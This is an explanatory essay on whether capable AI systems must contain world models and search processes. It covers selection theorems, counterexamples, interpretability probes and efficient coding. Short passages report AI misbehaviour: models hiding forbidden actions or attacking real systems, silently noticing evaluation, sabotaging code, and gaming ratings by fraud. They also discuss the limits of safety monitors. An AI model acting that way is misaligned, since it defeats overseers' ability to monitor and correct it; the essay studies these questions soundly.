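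Garrabrant thought the question needed better definitions, and mostly expected the answer to be no. Defining agent-like behavior as behavior that only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the answer trivially yes. He also wanted to allow for planning outside the system. For example, an engineer could work out every delivery route in advance and give a robot the list, so that the robot only has to read from it. In his longer version of the question, the agent-like architecture can therefore be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

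This version is too weak to predict what is inside an AI system, since people are part of the causal history of every trained network. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, wrote down what a theorem about the system itself would have to show, and Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) explains it at length. Under such a theorem, a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states would very probably contain a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system gets larger or the optimization behind it gets stronger.

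Without the delivery robot, this morning's parcels could end up in any of thousands of places. With it, nearly all of them reach the addresses on their labels, even if it rains or a road closes. Wentworth added the word "robustly" to Kwa's statement after a comment by Thane Ruthenis. An ordinary thermostat controls a room's temperature with one simple rule, but Ruthenis had in mind one that could keep the room warm while a hostile civilization tried to cool it.

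### A problem goes in and a plan comes out

Wentworth defines search only by its inputs and outputs. A search process takes in a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. The robot's route planner counts if it takes in any address in town and returns a list of turns, whatever method it uses. It doesn't have to list possible actions, predict the result of each and pick the best, which is how many people picture search.

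The interface also has to carry all the information that passes between the search process and everything else. Statisticians call variables that separate one part of a system from the rest in this way a *Markov blanket*. If you know which address went into the planner and which turns came out, looking at the robot's cameras or battery reveals nothing more about the planner's internal calculations. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the planner doesn't violate this condition, because the flip carries no information about the rest of the robot.

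The world model should be a similar part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Wentworth left open what these queries look like. The queries and their answers also cross the planner's boundary, so its blanket has to include them.

Results about behavioral equivalence don't count under these rules. Coherence theorems and the original good regulator theorem would also hold for a robot that reads its routes from a list. The newer theorems don't solve the problem either. Richens and colleagues show that one can recover a model from a capable agent's policy, and Nayebi shows that the agent's memory must keep certain distinctions, but neither result implies that the agent has a separate search process. Wentworth also excluded solutions that assume an environment with no hidden state, and the main theorem of Richens and colleagues makes that assumption.

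Wentworth set a higher bar for a disproof than for a proof. A proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to work in all of them. For example, Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Wentworth would not accept a disproof that applies this theorem by treating agents and environments as arbitrary programs, because real environments are far more regular. For instance, signals travel at a limited speed, and the laws of physics are the same everywhere.

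Kwa offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and proved it before Wentworth did. A disproof also qualified if it came with a proof of a well-motivated weaker statement, and partial progress would earn part of the money. The prize was to shrink to zero over about a year, so it ran out around mid-2023. Kwa does not appear to have announced a winner. *Agent structure problem*, a summary by the research group Dovetail, mentions the bounty and still calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture".

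### Leaving choices until run time

The main argument for the conjecture comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how training might produce systems that do their own optimizing. Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) adopts and extends it.

Suppose the robot's town has 1,000 addresses. A list of the best route from each address to every other has 999,000 entries. If twenty of the roads can each be open or closed on any given day, the list needs a separate set of routes for each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of closures, or roughly a trillion routes in total. A robot with a map and a route-finding procedure can read the day's closures and work out a route when it needs one. If a twenty-first road starts closing on some days, the list doubles in length, but the map needs only one more entry.

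When the right choice depends on the situation, storing a way of choosing takes much less space than storing all the choices. Wentworth argues that selection favors the more compact option. A behavior that needs fewer of a network's parameters leaves the others free to vary, so it is a broader optimum and easier for training to find.

A compact planner might still be too slow to be useful. Wentworth answers that there are general ways to find shortcuts. One is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve what is left, and use the solution as a guide. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the best path is a straight line to the exit, so it makes sense to first explore directions that reduce the straight-line distance. Such shortcuts usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full calendar should start by looking for a free hour, whether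 they are planning a workout or a trip to the grocery store.

Planning also involves solving smaller problems of the same kind. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. A single procedure that accepts any pair of cities can handle every stage, and Wentworth expects this to favor search processes that accept many different goals.

Ruthenis added a reason that doesn't depend on economy. Agents often face new situations, for which they can't have memorized an answer. If failure in them is fatal, selection directly favors generality. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

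Ivan Vendrov, who had earlier argued that gradient descent doesn't select for internal search, found the point about shortcuts persuasive but rejected the one about compactness. He said the usual training methods favor parameters whose squares have a small sum, which is not the same as favoring a short program. He also argued that if most parameters were free to vary, developers should be able to shrink a model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by a factor of 10 to 100. As of 2022, he thought they could shrink one only by a factor of about two before performance fell sharply.

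Lucius Bushnaq replied that an optimum with half its directions free would already be very broad. The free directions also may not line up with individual parameters, in which case nobody could delete the unused ones. These points answer the objection about shrinking models. But the claim that training favors short procedures still needs a proof, and a short procedure need not have a separate model and planner.

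### A virus, a hacked computer and evolution

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, tested the conjecture in comments under Wentworth's post on the agent-like structure problem. He looked for things that control distant parts of the world without planning.

One example was a virus that makes people all over the world cough. Adam Jermyn replied that a virus that never changes doesn't control anything robustly, because immune systems adapt and people develop vaccines. If the virus evolves to get around these defenses, natural selection is doing the steering.

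Flint also imagined finding a security flaw in Linux and programming a computer to wait 24 hours and then exploit the flaw to take over many other machines. Jermyn pointed out that the program works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent with a world model could look for another one. Eigil Rischel replied instead that very few of a computer's possible states contain such a program, so a theorem about what is "very likely" could ignore it. The program becomes likely only if we count the programmer as part of the system, and the programmer has a world model. Flint answered that a random collection of atoms is even less likely to form a programmer than to form the program. For Rischel's reply to work, a theorem would have to specify the probability distribution it uses. In a selection theorem, this would presumably be the distribution of systems that the selection process produces.

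Natural selection was the hardest case. A species can spread from one place and reshape every habitat it reaches. If we treat its generations as a single system, its DNA contains information about the world, and mutation and selection amount to a very shortsighted search. Jermyn found that calling these a world model and a planning process required so many caveats that the concepts might be wrong for this case. Garrabrant had wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution, but with such a definition, we would learn much less about how a trained network works by finding agent-like structure in it.

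Flint then described a factory computer that sends out simple robots every day and makes more copies of the ones that collected the most material. It is hard to say where this system keeps a model or makes plans. In a second version, the computer also uses video from the robots to train a predictor of how well each possible robot program will do, and searches for the program with the best predicted performance. This version has an obvious world model and search process. Its designers added them to make the system improve faster, but the first version was already steering the world toward the same result.

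Wentworth had told Flint that a single physical counterexample could in principle refute the conjecture, but that he wouldn't be surprised if one only revealed something missing from the description of the problem. This is reasonable while the problem is informal, and adding "robustly" did improve the description. But it also means that no one can refute the conjecture until someone defines its terms precisely.

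### An agent that never stores its model

Flint's strongest case was an agent that makes good plans but never stores an overall picture of the world. It works as follows:

1. Start with any plan.
2. Generate several possible world models at random.
3. Score each model by how well it fits the observations so far.
4. For each model, change the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it if that model were true. Make larger changes for models with higher scores.
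5. Discard the models and return to step 2.

Suppose the robot has to decide how many minutes early to leave, and the cost of a wrong choice grows with the square of the error. It considers three models, in which the bridge causes a delay of 10, 20 or 40 minutes, and their scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. An ordinary agent would combine these into an expected delay of 24 minutes and leave 24 minutes early. Flint's agent keeps nudging its plan toward 10, 20 and 40, and the nudges balance when

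0.2 × (10 − 24) + 0.5 × (20 − 24) + 0.3 × (40 − 24) = 0

If the steps are small enough, it also ends up leaving about 24 minutes early. But it never calculates an expected delay, and the number 24 appears only as its plan.

Flint claimed that this conversion works for any agent with separate modeling and planning, as long as both use something like gradient descent. Given enough time, the converted agent reaches the same plan as the original. So no theorem can show from good performance alone that an agent stores an overall world model separately from its planning.

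The example doesn't refute Kwa's version, which says only that such structure is very likely. It also doesn't show that an agent can plan without models, because Flint's agent constantly generates and scores them. A commenter asked whether finding the best models was still a separate modeling process. Flint suspected that the two processes could be tangled further, until it was hard to say objectively that the agent was forming a model.

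The converted agent generally needs more computation, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate modeling from planning. Suppose the robot makes 50 deliveries a day and must score 1,000 models to make a good plan. If it stores the combined result, it can score the models once each morning and use the result for every delivery. The converted agent has to score them again for each delivery, which adds up to 50,000 scores a day. Selection that penalizes computing time would therefore favor storing what the agent has learned about the world. But it might not favor keeping the planner cleanly separate, since programmers often make software faster by merging separate parts.

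### Altair's formalization

In early 2024, Alex Altair led a team of six at AI Safety Camp that tried to make the problem precise. They did not have time to find and prove a theorem, but Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) sets out what one would need:

1. **A setting.** At each step, a policy receives an observation, updates its memory and chooses an action. The environment then changes in response and produces the next observation.
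2. **A class of environments.** They have to be varied, or a simple trick may be enough. For example, keeping to the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops.
3. **A class of policies.** It should include planners, lookup tables and everything in between. Each policy needs an internal structure and a length, as a computer program has.
4. **A performance threshold.** Every policy runs in every environment for t steps. Those that fall short of ideal performance by more than δ are out.
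5. **A limit on length.** Policies whose descriptions are longer than n bits are also out. The limit must leave room for at least one true agent.
6. **A measure of agent structure.** It might be 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent.

The hope is that every remaining policy π satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

where, for any fixed n, ε approaches 0 as t grows and δ shrinks. (The post has δ growing, which would make sense for a required level of performance but not for a shortfall.) If ε were 0.1 for a network of a certain size, running time and level of performance, the network would have an agent structure of at least 0.9. Developers could then work out a minimum degree of agency without looking inside it.

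Altair stressed that this is not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms are undefined. The measure of agent structure is the hardest to define. It has to recognize a world model, a planning module and a representation of values in any program, however they are arranged. The limit might also hold only in a weaker form, for example if ε shrinks with time but not with better performance. Altair listed other possible results, including that policies with above-average performance have at least some agent structure, or that agent structure is formally undecidable.

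Flint's agent is a problem for this version. It performs as well as an ordinary agent if it has enough computing time, and its program isn't much longer. Flint's agent would pass all the filters, because none of them restricts how much a policy computes between observations. The inequality could then hold only if the measure gave Flint's agent a score close to 1. Otherwise the theorem would need a limit on computing time as well as on program length.

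### Lookup tables

The limit on length is meant to exclude policies that have memorized everything, such as a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. For any policy, some lookup table behaves identically for a given number of steps, so behavior in that period can't distinguish the two.

Such tables quickly become enormous. If there are 10 possible observations at each step, a table needs 10^20 rows for the twentieth step alone. Even at one bit per row, those rows would fill 12.5 million one-terabyte drives, and each further step would require ten times as many. A program that calculates its actions doesn't have to grow in this way. Altair points out that if someone compresses the table, the structure of the compression becomes the structure of the resulting program. Altair also suggested adding environments until the table has no row for some situation.

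In practice, no one can test a system on 10^20 sequences, and a table only needs rows for the situations that actually come up. Alfred Harwood, a member of Altair's team, calculated how many tests are enough to rule one out. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), a lookup table is a program that stores some representation of every input and its output and searches through them for a match. The stored representations can be short codes, so the inputs don't have to appear in full. Suppose the table has m entries in total, counting both inputs and outputs, and the i-th distinct entry appears nᵢ times. The table then takes up at least

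n₁ log₂(m/n₁) + n₂ log₂(m/n₂) + …

bits, with one term for each distinct entry. If all the entries are different, this comes to m log₂ m.

Harwood's example is a program one million bits long that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of its input. Since m log₂ m reaches a million when m is about 63,000, the program can't be a lookup table if it answers about 31,500 different inputs correctly. Ruling out a lookup table takes more tests when many inputs share an output. For a program that answers only "bridge" or "tunnel", each half the time, the formula gives about 53,500 tests.

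The result depends on requiring the table to store its inputs. Programmers often store only the answers, in a fixed order, and find each one by its position. In the town where twenty roads can each be open or closed, 1,048,576 reports are possible. A million-bit list with one bit per report, 0 for the bridge and 1 for the tunnel, could cover about 95 percent of them. A program that uses this list could pass far more than 53,500 tests, although it is a lookup table in the everyday sense.

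Commenters raised the related problem of mixed programs. For example, a program might take the last digit of a number and then look up that digit's square in a list of ten. Harwood didn't count this as a lookup table, because finding the last digit captures something real about the function. Another commenter replied that almost all real programs are mixtures, and that which procedure a program uses usually matters more than whether it uses a table.

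Harwood described the result as a very weak selection theorem. It excludes one kind of structure, but what remains could be a planner or a collection of rules of thumb. A stronger theorem would also have to distinguish between these two. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a February 2026 talk by Winter Cross, "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured". Its title refers to some structure, but not specifically that of an agent.

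### Are language models a counterexample?

Dovetail suggests that if the conjecture is false, developers may be able to build systems that perform reliably in many environments without agent-like internal structure, and that these would be less dangerous. In March 2026, a forum user called niplav argued in *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* that such systems may already exist. The post notes that the language models of early 2026 were very capable but didn't seem to pursue goals as relentlessly as people in 2019 would have expected from systems with such abilities.

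The post explains this by proposing that a language model stores a huge number of short calculations, or circuits, and combines those that suit the input. Such a model would fall between a lookup table and a planner, because it stores small procedures rather than finished answers. As evidence, niplav observed that models working on a hard problem often try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to build a new plan. Their misbehavior also looked opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme.

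These are observations of behavior, so they can't settle what is inside the models. A planner with a poor world model might also jump from one strategy to another. Several commenters said that humans mostly rely on shallow habits too, and still plan by combining many thoughts. They also disputed niplav's view that a model can pass on only about ten bits at a time, the content of one word or word fragment. They said later steps can read some of the internal results of earlier ones. niplav concedes that long written reasoning might make the post's whole picture irrelevant.

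One commenter suggested a reason gradient descent might produce collections of circuits even though evolution produced general learners. Evolution tests a random mutation over an entire lifetime, in which a general ability can be useful thousands of times. Gradient descent calculates which changes would most improve performance on particular examples, so it may favor narrow fixes. Another commenter objected that evolution has mostly produced narrow intelligence, with humans as an exception. No one in the discussion tested the first commenter's idea, but if it is right, the conjecture could hold for one selection process and fail for another, even if both produce equally capable systems.

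Written reasoning also makes a search process harder to locate. A language model may write a plan, predict what would go wrong, and revise the plan before it acts. This is a search, but it takes place over many steps and partly in the text. The model, the text and the surrounding software could together have the structure Wentworth described, even if no part of the network takes in a goal and returns a plan.

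## Using selection theorems to interpret trained networks

Researchers who want to know whether a network contains a planner can also open it up and look. The field that does this is called *interpretability*, and it tries to work out what a network's parameters and internal activity do. In June 2022 Wentworth proposed using selection theorems to guide the search, in a post titled *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?*

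Wentworth complained that interpretability researchers have to redo much of their work whenever a new network comes out, and even more when the architecture or the kind of data changes. Physicists, by contrast, worked out the laws of mechanics once and have reused them since. He thought companies had little financial reason to invest in interpretability because most of what they learned from one network would be useless for the next.

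### Backward, then forward

The proposal has three steps, which Wentworth illustrated with an unspecified "filter". A commenter mentioned a real one, a set of neurons in an image network that respond to boundaries between finely detailed and smooth areas.

1. Researchers find this filter in network A. They don't need a theorem, because existing tools can do it.
2. They work backward to the feature of the training photos that selected for the filter. A plausible answer is the edges of objects, since photographers often put a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. To derive this answer instead of guessing it, they would need a theorem showing that many kinds of network learn natural abstractions, and which circuits represent which abstractions. No such theorem exists.
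3. They work forward to network B, which has a different architecture but trained on similar photos. The theorem would predict that B also represents these edges and describe what the representation looks like in B. No theorem does this either. The theorem about natural latents comes closest, but it doesn't say where in a network to look.

The backward step is also difficult because something other than blurred backgrounds might select for the filter. A typical selection theorem would show only that photos with blurred backgrounds select for it. If many of the photos also have captions printed on a plain strip, the filter might have developed to find the captions, and a network trained on photos without captions might not have it. To reason backward, researchers need a theorem that also rules out other causes.

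Wentworth acknowledged that the theorems were missing and suggested using experiments to help find them. For example, researchers could train a network on photos in which everything is in focus and check whether the filter still appears. If it doesn't, they have learned something about its cause even without a theorem.

He also argued that a structure which doesn't appear robustly is an accident of one network, so it probably wouldn't have been useful for understanding future ones. This makes sense if the aim is reusable knowledge, but someone checking a particular AI system for safety also needs to find the accidents, such as a tendency, learned from one unusual set of training data, to sabotage code.

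### Why not match the networks directly?

Wentworth objected to skipping the environment and looking for a part of B that is wired like the filter in A, because this kind of search is NP-complete. In practice, the work can grow extremely fast as networks get larger. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose just ten neurons out of a thousand.

The commenter who had mentioned the filter suggested, as a shortcut, showing both networks the same images and looking for neurons in B that respond as the filter's neurons do in A. With a thousand neurons in each network, this takes only a million comparisons. One could then repeat the process for the neurons that feed into the matching ones. The commenter expected this to work less well for agents, or for networks that read sentences, because suitable test inputs are harder to construct.

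Wentworth replied that single neurons may be the wrong thing to compare. Suppose A has one neuron that responds to blurred edges, e, and another that responds to color, c, while B has neurons that respond to e + c and e − c. If e and c vary independently and by the same amount, each of B's neurons has a correlation of only 0.71 with e. No neuron in B is a good match for A's edge neuron, even though the sum of B's two neurons is 2e.

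Researchers now disagree about how often networks mix things in this way. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) argues that the best-known evidence for this mixing was misleading. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) similarly reports that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once. If this is right, the commenter's shortcut is more promising than it looked in 2022. But it would also support Wentworth's original complaint, because a belief that much of the field based on an early architecture would not hold for later ones.

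Another suggestion was to have a neural network do the matching. Wentworth answered that we only need interpretability because we don't trust these systems without checking them, so we shouldn't rely on one to explain another. A commenter objected that people could check any match the network proposed, so it would only be directing their attention. But Wentworth thinks most of an interpretability method's value for alignment comes from guaranteeing "that we didn't miss anything". If a tool finds only some problems, developers who keep trying designs until one passes may select for problems the tool can't detect.

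Suppose 95 of every 100 designs are dangerous, and a tool catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never flags a safe one. On average, it will pass 5 safe designs and 9.5 dangerous ones, so about two thirds of the designs that pass are dangerous.

Researchers have since tried something close to what Wentworth rejected. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before the release of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed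 their findings with other methods. The work shows that one network can help find things inside another, but it doesn't provide the guarantee Wentworth wanted.

### Describing the environment

A third commenter pointed out that the backward step requires a description of the environment's structure, and that finding this structure is the hard problem we use neural networks to solve. Wentworth agreed. He said one would need a whole theory of which structures the environment contains and how to represent them, which was why he had started with abstraction.

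Wentworth expected these descriptions to be sums of local functions, each of which depends on only a small part of the world. In the filter example, each function might compare the sharpness on the two sides of a tiny patch of the image, and the sum would cover all the patches along an object's outline. Researchers might extract the functions from a trained network, but the network itself wouldn't be part of the description.

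Another commenter proposed starting experiments right away, using human judgments of similarity as a stand-in for natural abstractions. That would avoid waiting for the theory, but it assumes that human concepts are a good guide to what other learners find.

### Finding a world model

A selection theorem could tell researchers what kind of object to look for when they search a trained network for goals or world models. It could also give them grounds for thinking they had missed nothing important, but only if it proved more than the existence of a planner. A robot might have a planner that researchers can find and read, but also many reflexes that work without it.

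Existing theorems allow a modest check of this kind. Nayebi's memory theorem implies that a robot with low regret on bets about a bridge must keep some information about the bridge in its memory. If researchers find a map inside the robot that contains nothing about the bridge, they know the information is somewhere else. They can't use the theorem to detect that the map is missing information the bets don't test.

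Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that researchers should concentrate on interpreting an AI system's world model. Suppose they could read and edit everything a delivery company's AI system knows, but not its plans or goals. They could find its concept of a satisfied customer and train the system to pursue that instead of five-star ratings, which it might obtain by fraud. Or they could keep only the world model and train a new policy to use it.

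Ruthenis also expects the world model to be the easiest part to interpret. Many other parts of the system look up information in it, so its contents should have a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole model instead of deciphering one concept at a time. This argument doesn't apply to the system's individual rules of thumb, which may each have a different internal structure.

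Ruthenis cites Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem to support the claim that AI systems will have world models at all, but the theorem assumes that the system has a distinct memory. The experimental evidence Ruthenis cites is mixed. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked about the tower, the model answered as if it were in Rome, but when asked about Rome, it didn't mention the tower. Edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular cheeses either. Ruthenis suspects that a unified world model is there but hard to see, or that it will appear only in more capable systems.

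Finding the right concept may also be difficult. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that even if an AI system has concepts corresponding to what we care about, they could be very fuzzy. In a later *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis proposes building a world model with no agent attached, but concedes that the process that builds it might be dangerous.

### Redirecting a search

Wentworth thought that if a network has both natural abstractions and a general search process, developers could use them to align it directly. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he described finding the network's search process and its internal concept of what we want, then setting that concept as the search's goal. For the delivery robot, this would mean finding the planner and writing the right address into its input.

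This would solve the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the system's goal themselves, but they would still have to choose the right goal, which is the outer alignment problem. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, in which a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also expected that developers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, and build the goal out of the network's concepts rather than find it ready-made.

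Rohin Shah doubted that there would be a search worth redirecting. A system that can consider only ten plans depends mostly on whatever proposes them, and changing the goal doesn't change how the plans are proposed. He also asked how redirection would work in a system that keeps setting its own subgoals. Wentworth answered that developers should change only the outermost goal and let the system keep setting subgoals for it. Shah accepted that this could work in such a system, but still expected real systems to be more specialized and to rely less on search.

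Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. It searches through possible moves, but much of its strength comes from knowledge that is useful only for winning. If someone told it to maximize its number of pawns instead, its tables of solved endgames would be worthless. A redirected AI system might similarly lose to rivals that kept their original goals. The reply was that the most dangerous systems will be general ones, which have to handle many goals anyway. Both sides were guessing how future networks work, a question that a selection theorem would answer.

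### Plans inside a puzzle player

The best evidence of planning inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so players need to think ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network's designers gave it no explicit world model or planning procedure, but let it process each position three times before moving.

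They guessed that the network would plan with two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either could also be "never". They then trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict these facts from the network's internal activity. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the network stores for a square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar formulas that used only the board, so the network had information about its future moves.

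To test whether the network used this information, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

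| Layer | Player takes the long route | With random patterns | Player pushes a box along the long route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also improved with extra thinking time. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behavior became more accurate. The network seemed to extend its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and to drop routes that turned out to be blocked. It began to solve more levels if given extra thinking time at about the point in training when the probes could reliably detect its plans.

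Bush and colleagues did not use a selection theorem. They chose the two facts by reasoning that what happens to a square depends on its neighbors, and that the network's internal layout matches the board. This is an informal version of Wentworth's forward step, reasoning from the environment and the architecture to the network's internal structure.

The result is strong evidence of planning, but weaker evidence for the structure Wentworth described. The researchers changed the network's plan, not its goal, so they didn't show that one can redirect its search. The patterns for boxes are also a forecast as well as a plan, and the experiment doesn't separate a world model from the process that uses it. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but left open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

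### A shared workspace in language models

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported similar experiments on the company's Claude language models. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, estimates how a small change in a model's internal activity would affect its chance of outputting each word, now or later. It averages these effects over a thousand texts. The method can then be applied to the activity at one moment to list the words the model is disposed to output, even if it never outputs them.

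In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers swapped one such word for another. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but it answered 6 after they replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. When Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, replacing the rhyme word it had planned changed the whole line.

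The four answers about France suggest that many processes read from one shared representation, as Ruthenis would expect. The Eiffel Tower result still stands, because the swap changes the concept the model is currently processing, not the facts it has stored. The same information can also take a different path. In another experiment, after a swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude named French as the language of a Spanish passage but continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

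When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. This is an encouraging sign that complex plans have to pass through a part of the model that researchers can read. However, the patterns make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the basic lens can't pick out concepts that take more than one word or word fragment to express.

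This work was guided by a theory from neuroscience that the brain broadcasts a small amount of information to many specialized processes. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also argues informally that we should expect something similar in a language model, because a common format lets the model write an intermediate result once and use it in many ways. That is close to a selection argument, but nobody has proved that training favors such a format or shown under what conditions it would.

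### Shorter horizons

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team was now concentrating on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse engineering. Callum McDougall, from the 2022 modularity project, co-wrote that post with seven others.

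Lindsey gave practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Some models have also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better.

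These priorities conflict with Wentworth's view that partial interpretability is of little use for alignment. They also offer a different answer to his complaint about wasted work. Researchers can calculate a new Jacobian lens for each language model, or train new copies of the model to describe its activity, so they can reuse the method even if earlier findings don't apply to the new model. But they can't yet tell in advance when a new architecture will break the method, or show that it has missed nothing. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

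## Efficient coding: predicting neural structure from optimality

Neuroscientists were inferring internal structure from the environment decades before Wentworth proposed doing so for neural networks. According to the *efficient coding* hypothesis, sensory neurons carry as much information about natural surroundings as their physical limits allow. A researcher who knows the surroundings and the limits can calculate what the neurons should do and compare the answer with recordings. The calculation has most of the elements of a selection theorem, but it usually assumes that evolution or development has reached the optimum.

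### Redundancy in a nerve

In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) wrote that studying sensory neurons without asking what they are for is like studying a wing without knowing that birds fly. He proposed that the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain rewrite messages to remove redundancy while losing little information.

As with Wentworth's description lengths, a message with probability P counts as −log₂ P bits. A channel's *capacity* is the most information it could carry under its physical limits. Its *redundancy* is the share of that capacity its messages leave unused:

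redundancy = 1 − (average information / capacity)

Barlow's example was a relay with two incoming nerve fibers, A and B, and two outgoing ones, X and Y. At any moment, each fiber either fires an impulse or stays silent. If the inputs have the probabilities in the table, the relay can save impulses by representing the most common inputs with the outputs that need the fewest.

| Input | Probability | Impulses if copied | Output after recoding | Impulses after recoding |
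|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 0.80 | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| A and B | 0.15 | 2 | X | 1 |
| A alone | 0.04 | 1 | Y | 1 |
| B alone | 0.01 | 1 | X and Y | 2 |

The average number of impulses falls from 0.35 to 0.21. Each input still has its own output, so no information is lost and the messages still carry 0.92 bits. Capacity, which in Barlow's formula depends on how often the fibers fire, falls from 1.34 bits to 0.97, so redundancy drops from 31 percent to 5 percent.

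After recoding, Y fires exactly when A and B differ. Barlow predicted that real neurons would similarly respond to complex features of their inputs. He also predicted that familiar stimuli would produce fewer impulses, and that the code would change when the probabilities of the stimuli changed.

The example ignores noise, and Barlow conceded that his assumptions were too simple. He thought it safest to assume that the nervous system is efficient, because researchers could easily build any particular inefficiency they discovered into the hypothesis. Critics later made this flexibility one of their main objections to the approach.

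### Four response levels and a fly's eye

The simplest case concerns one neuron with a limited range of responses. If it has four levels and each occurs a quarter of the time, it carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is its capacity. Suppose instead that each level covers an equal range of light contrasts, but natural contrasts are mostly low, so the levels occur in proportions 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The neuron then carries

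0.70 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 2.32 + 0.08 × 3.64 + 0.02 × 5.64 ≈ 1.23 bits

and its redundancy is about 39 percent. It could carry the full 2 bits if the boundaries between levels moved so that each level covered a quarter of the inputs. This would give it finer distinctions among common contrasts and coarser ones among rare contrasts.

The same reasoning applies to a neuron with a continuous range of responses. If 70 percent of natural contrasts are below a certain value, the response to that value should be 70 percent of the way up the neuron's range. The best response curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of the inputs.

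In *A simple coding procedure enhances a neuron's information capacity*, Laughlin (1981) tested this prediction on large monopolar cells, which receive signals from the light receptors in a blowfly's eye. He measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and calculated their cumulative distribution. He then recorded the cells' voltage responses to sudden changes in contrast. The responses closely followed the predicted curve.

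This is a strong result because the contrasts determined the shape of the curve before anyone compared it with the cells' responses. But the prediction assumes that every response level has the same noise and uses the same energy. Evolution, development and short-term adaptation could all produce the match, so the result doesn't establish how it came about.

Later experiments on a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly came closer to a causal test. When the experimenters changed the distribution of velocities the fly saw, the neuron rescaled its responses, and the new scaling was the one that transmitted the most information. This supports Barlow's prediction that codes change with the probabilities of stimuli, at least for adaptation within a single animal's life.

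### Sparse codes for natural images

Laughlin predicted one curve. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to predict what a whole population of cells responds to. Each *simple cell* in the primary visual cortex responds best to something like a short edge at a particular place, angle and scale.

Their model describes a small piece of an image as a sum of patterns, each multiplied by a strength a. It learns the patterns by minimizing

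cost = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of a penalty on each strength)

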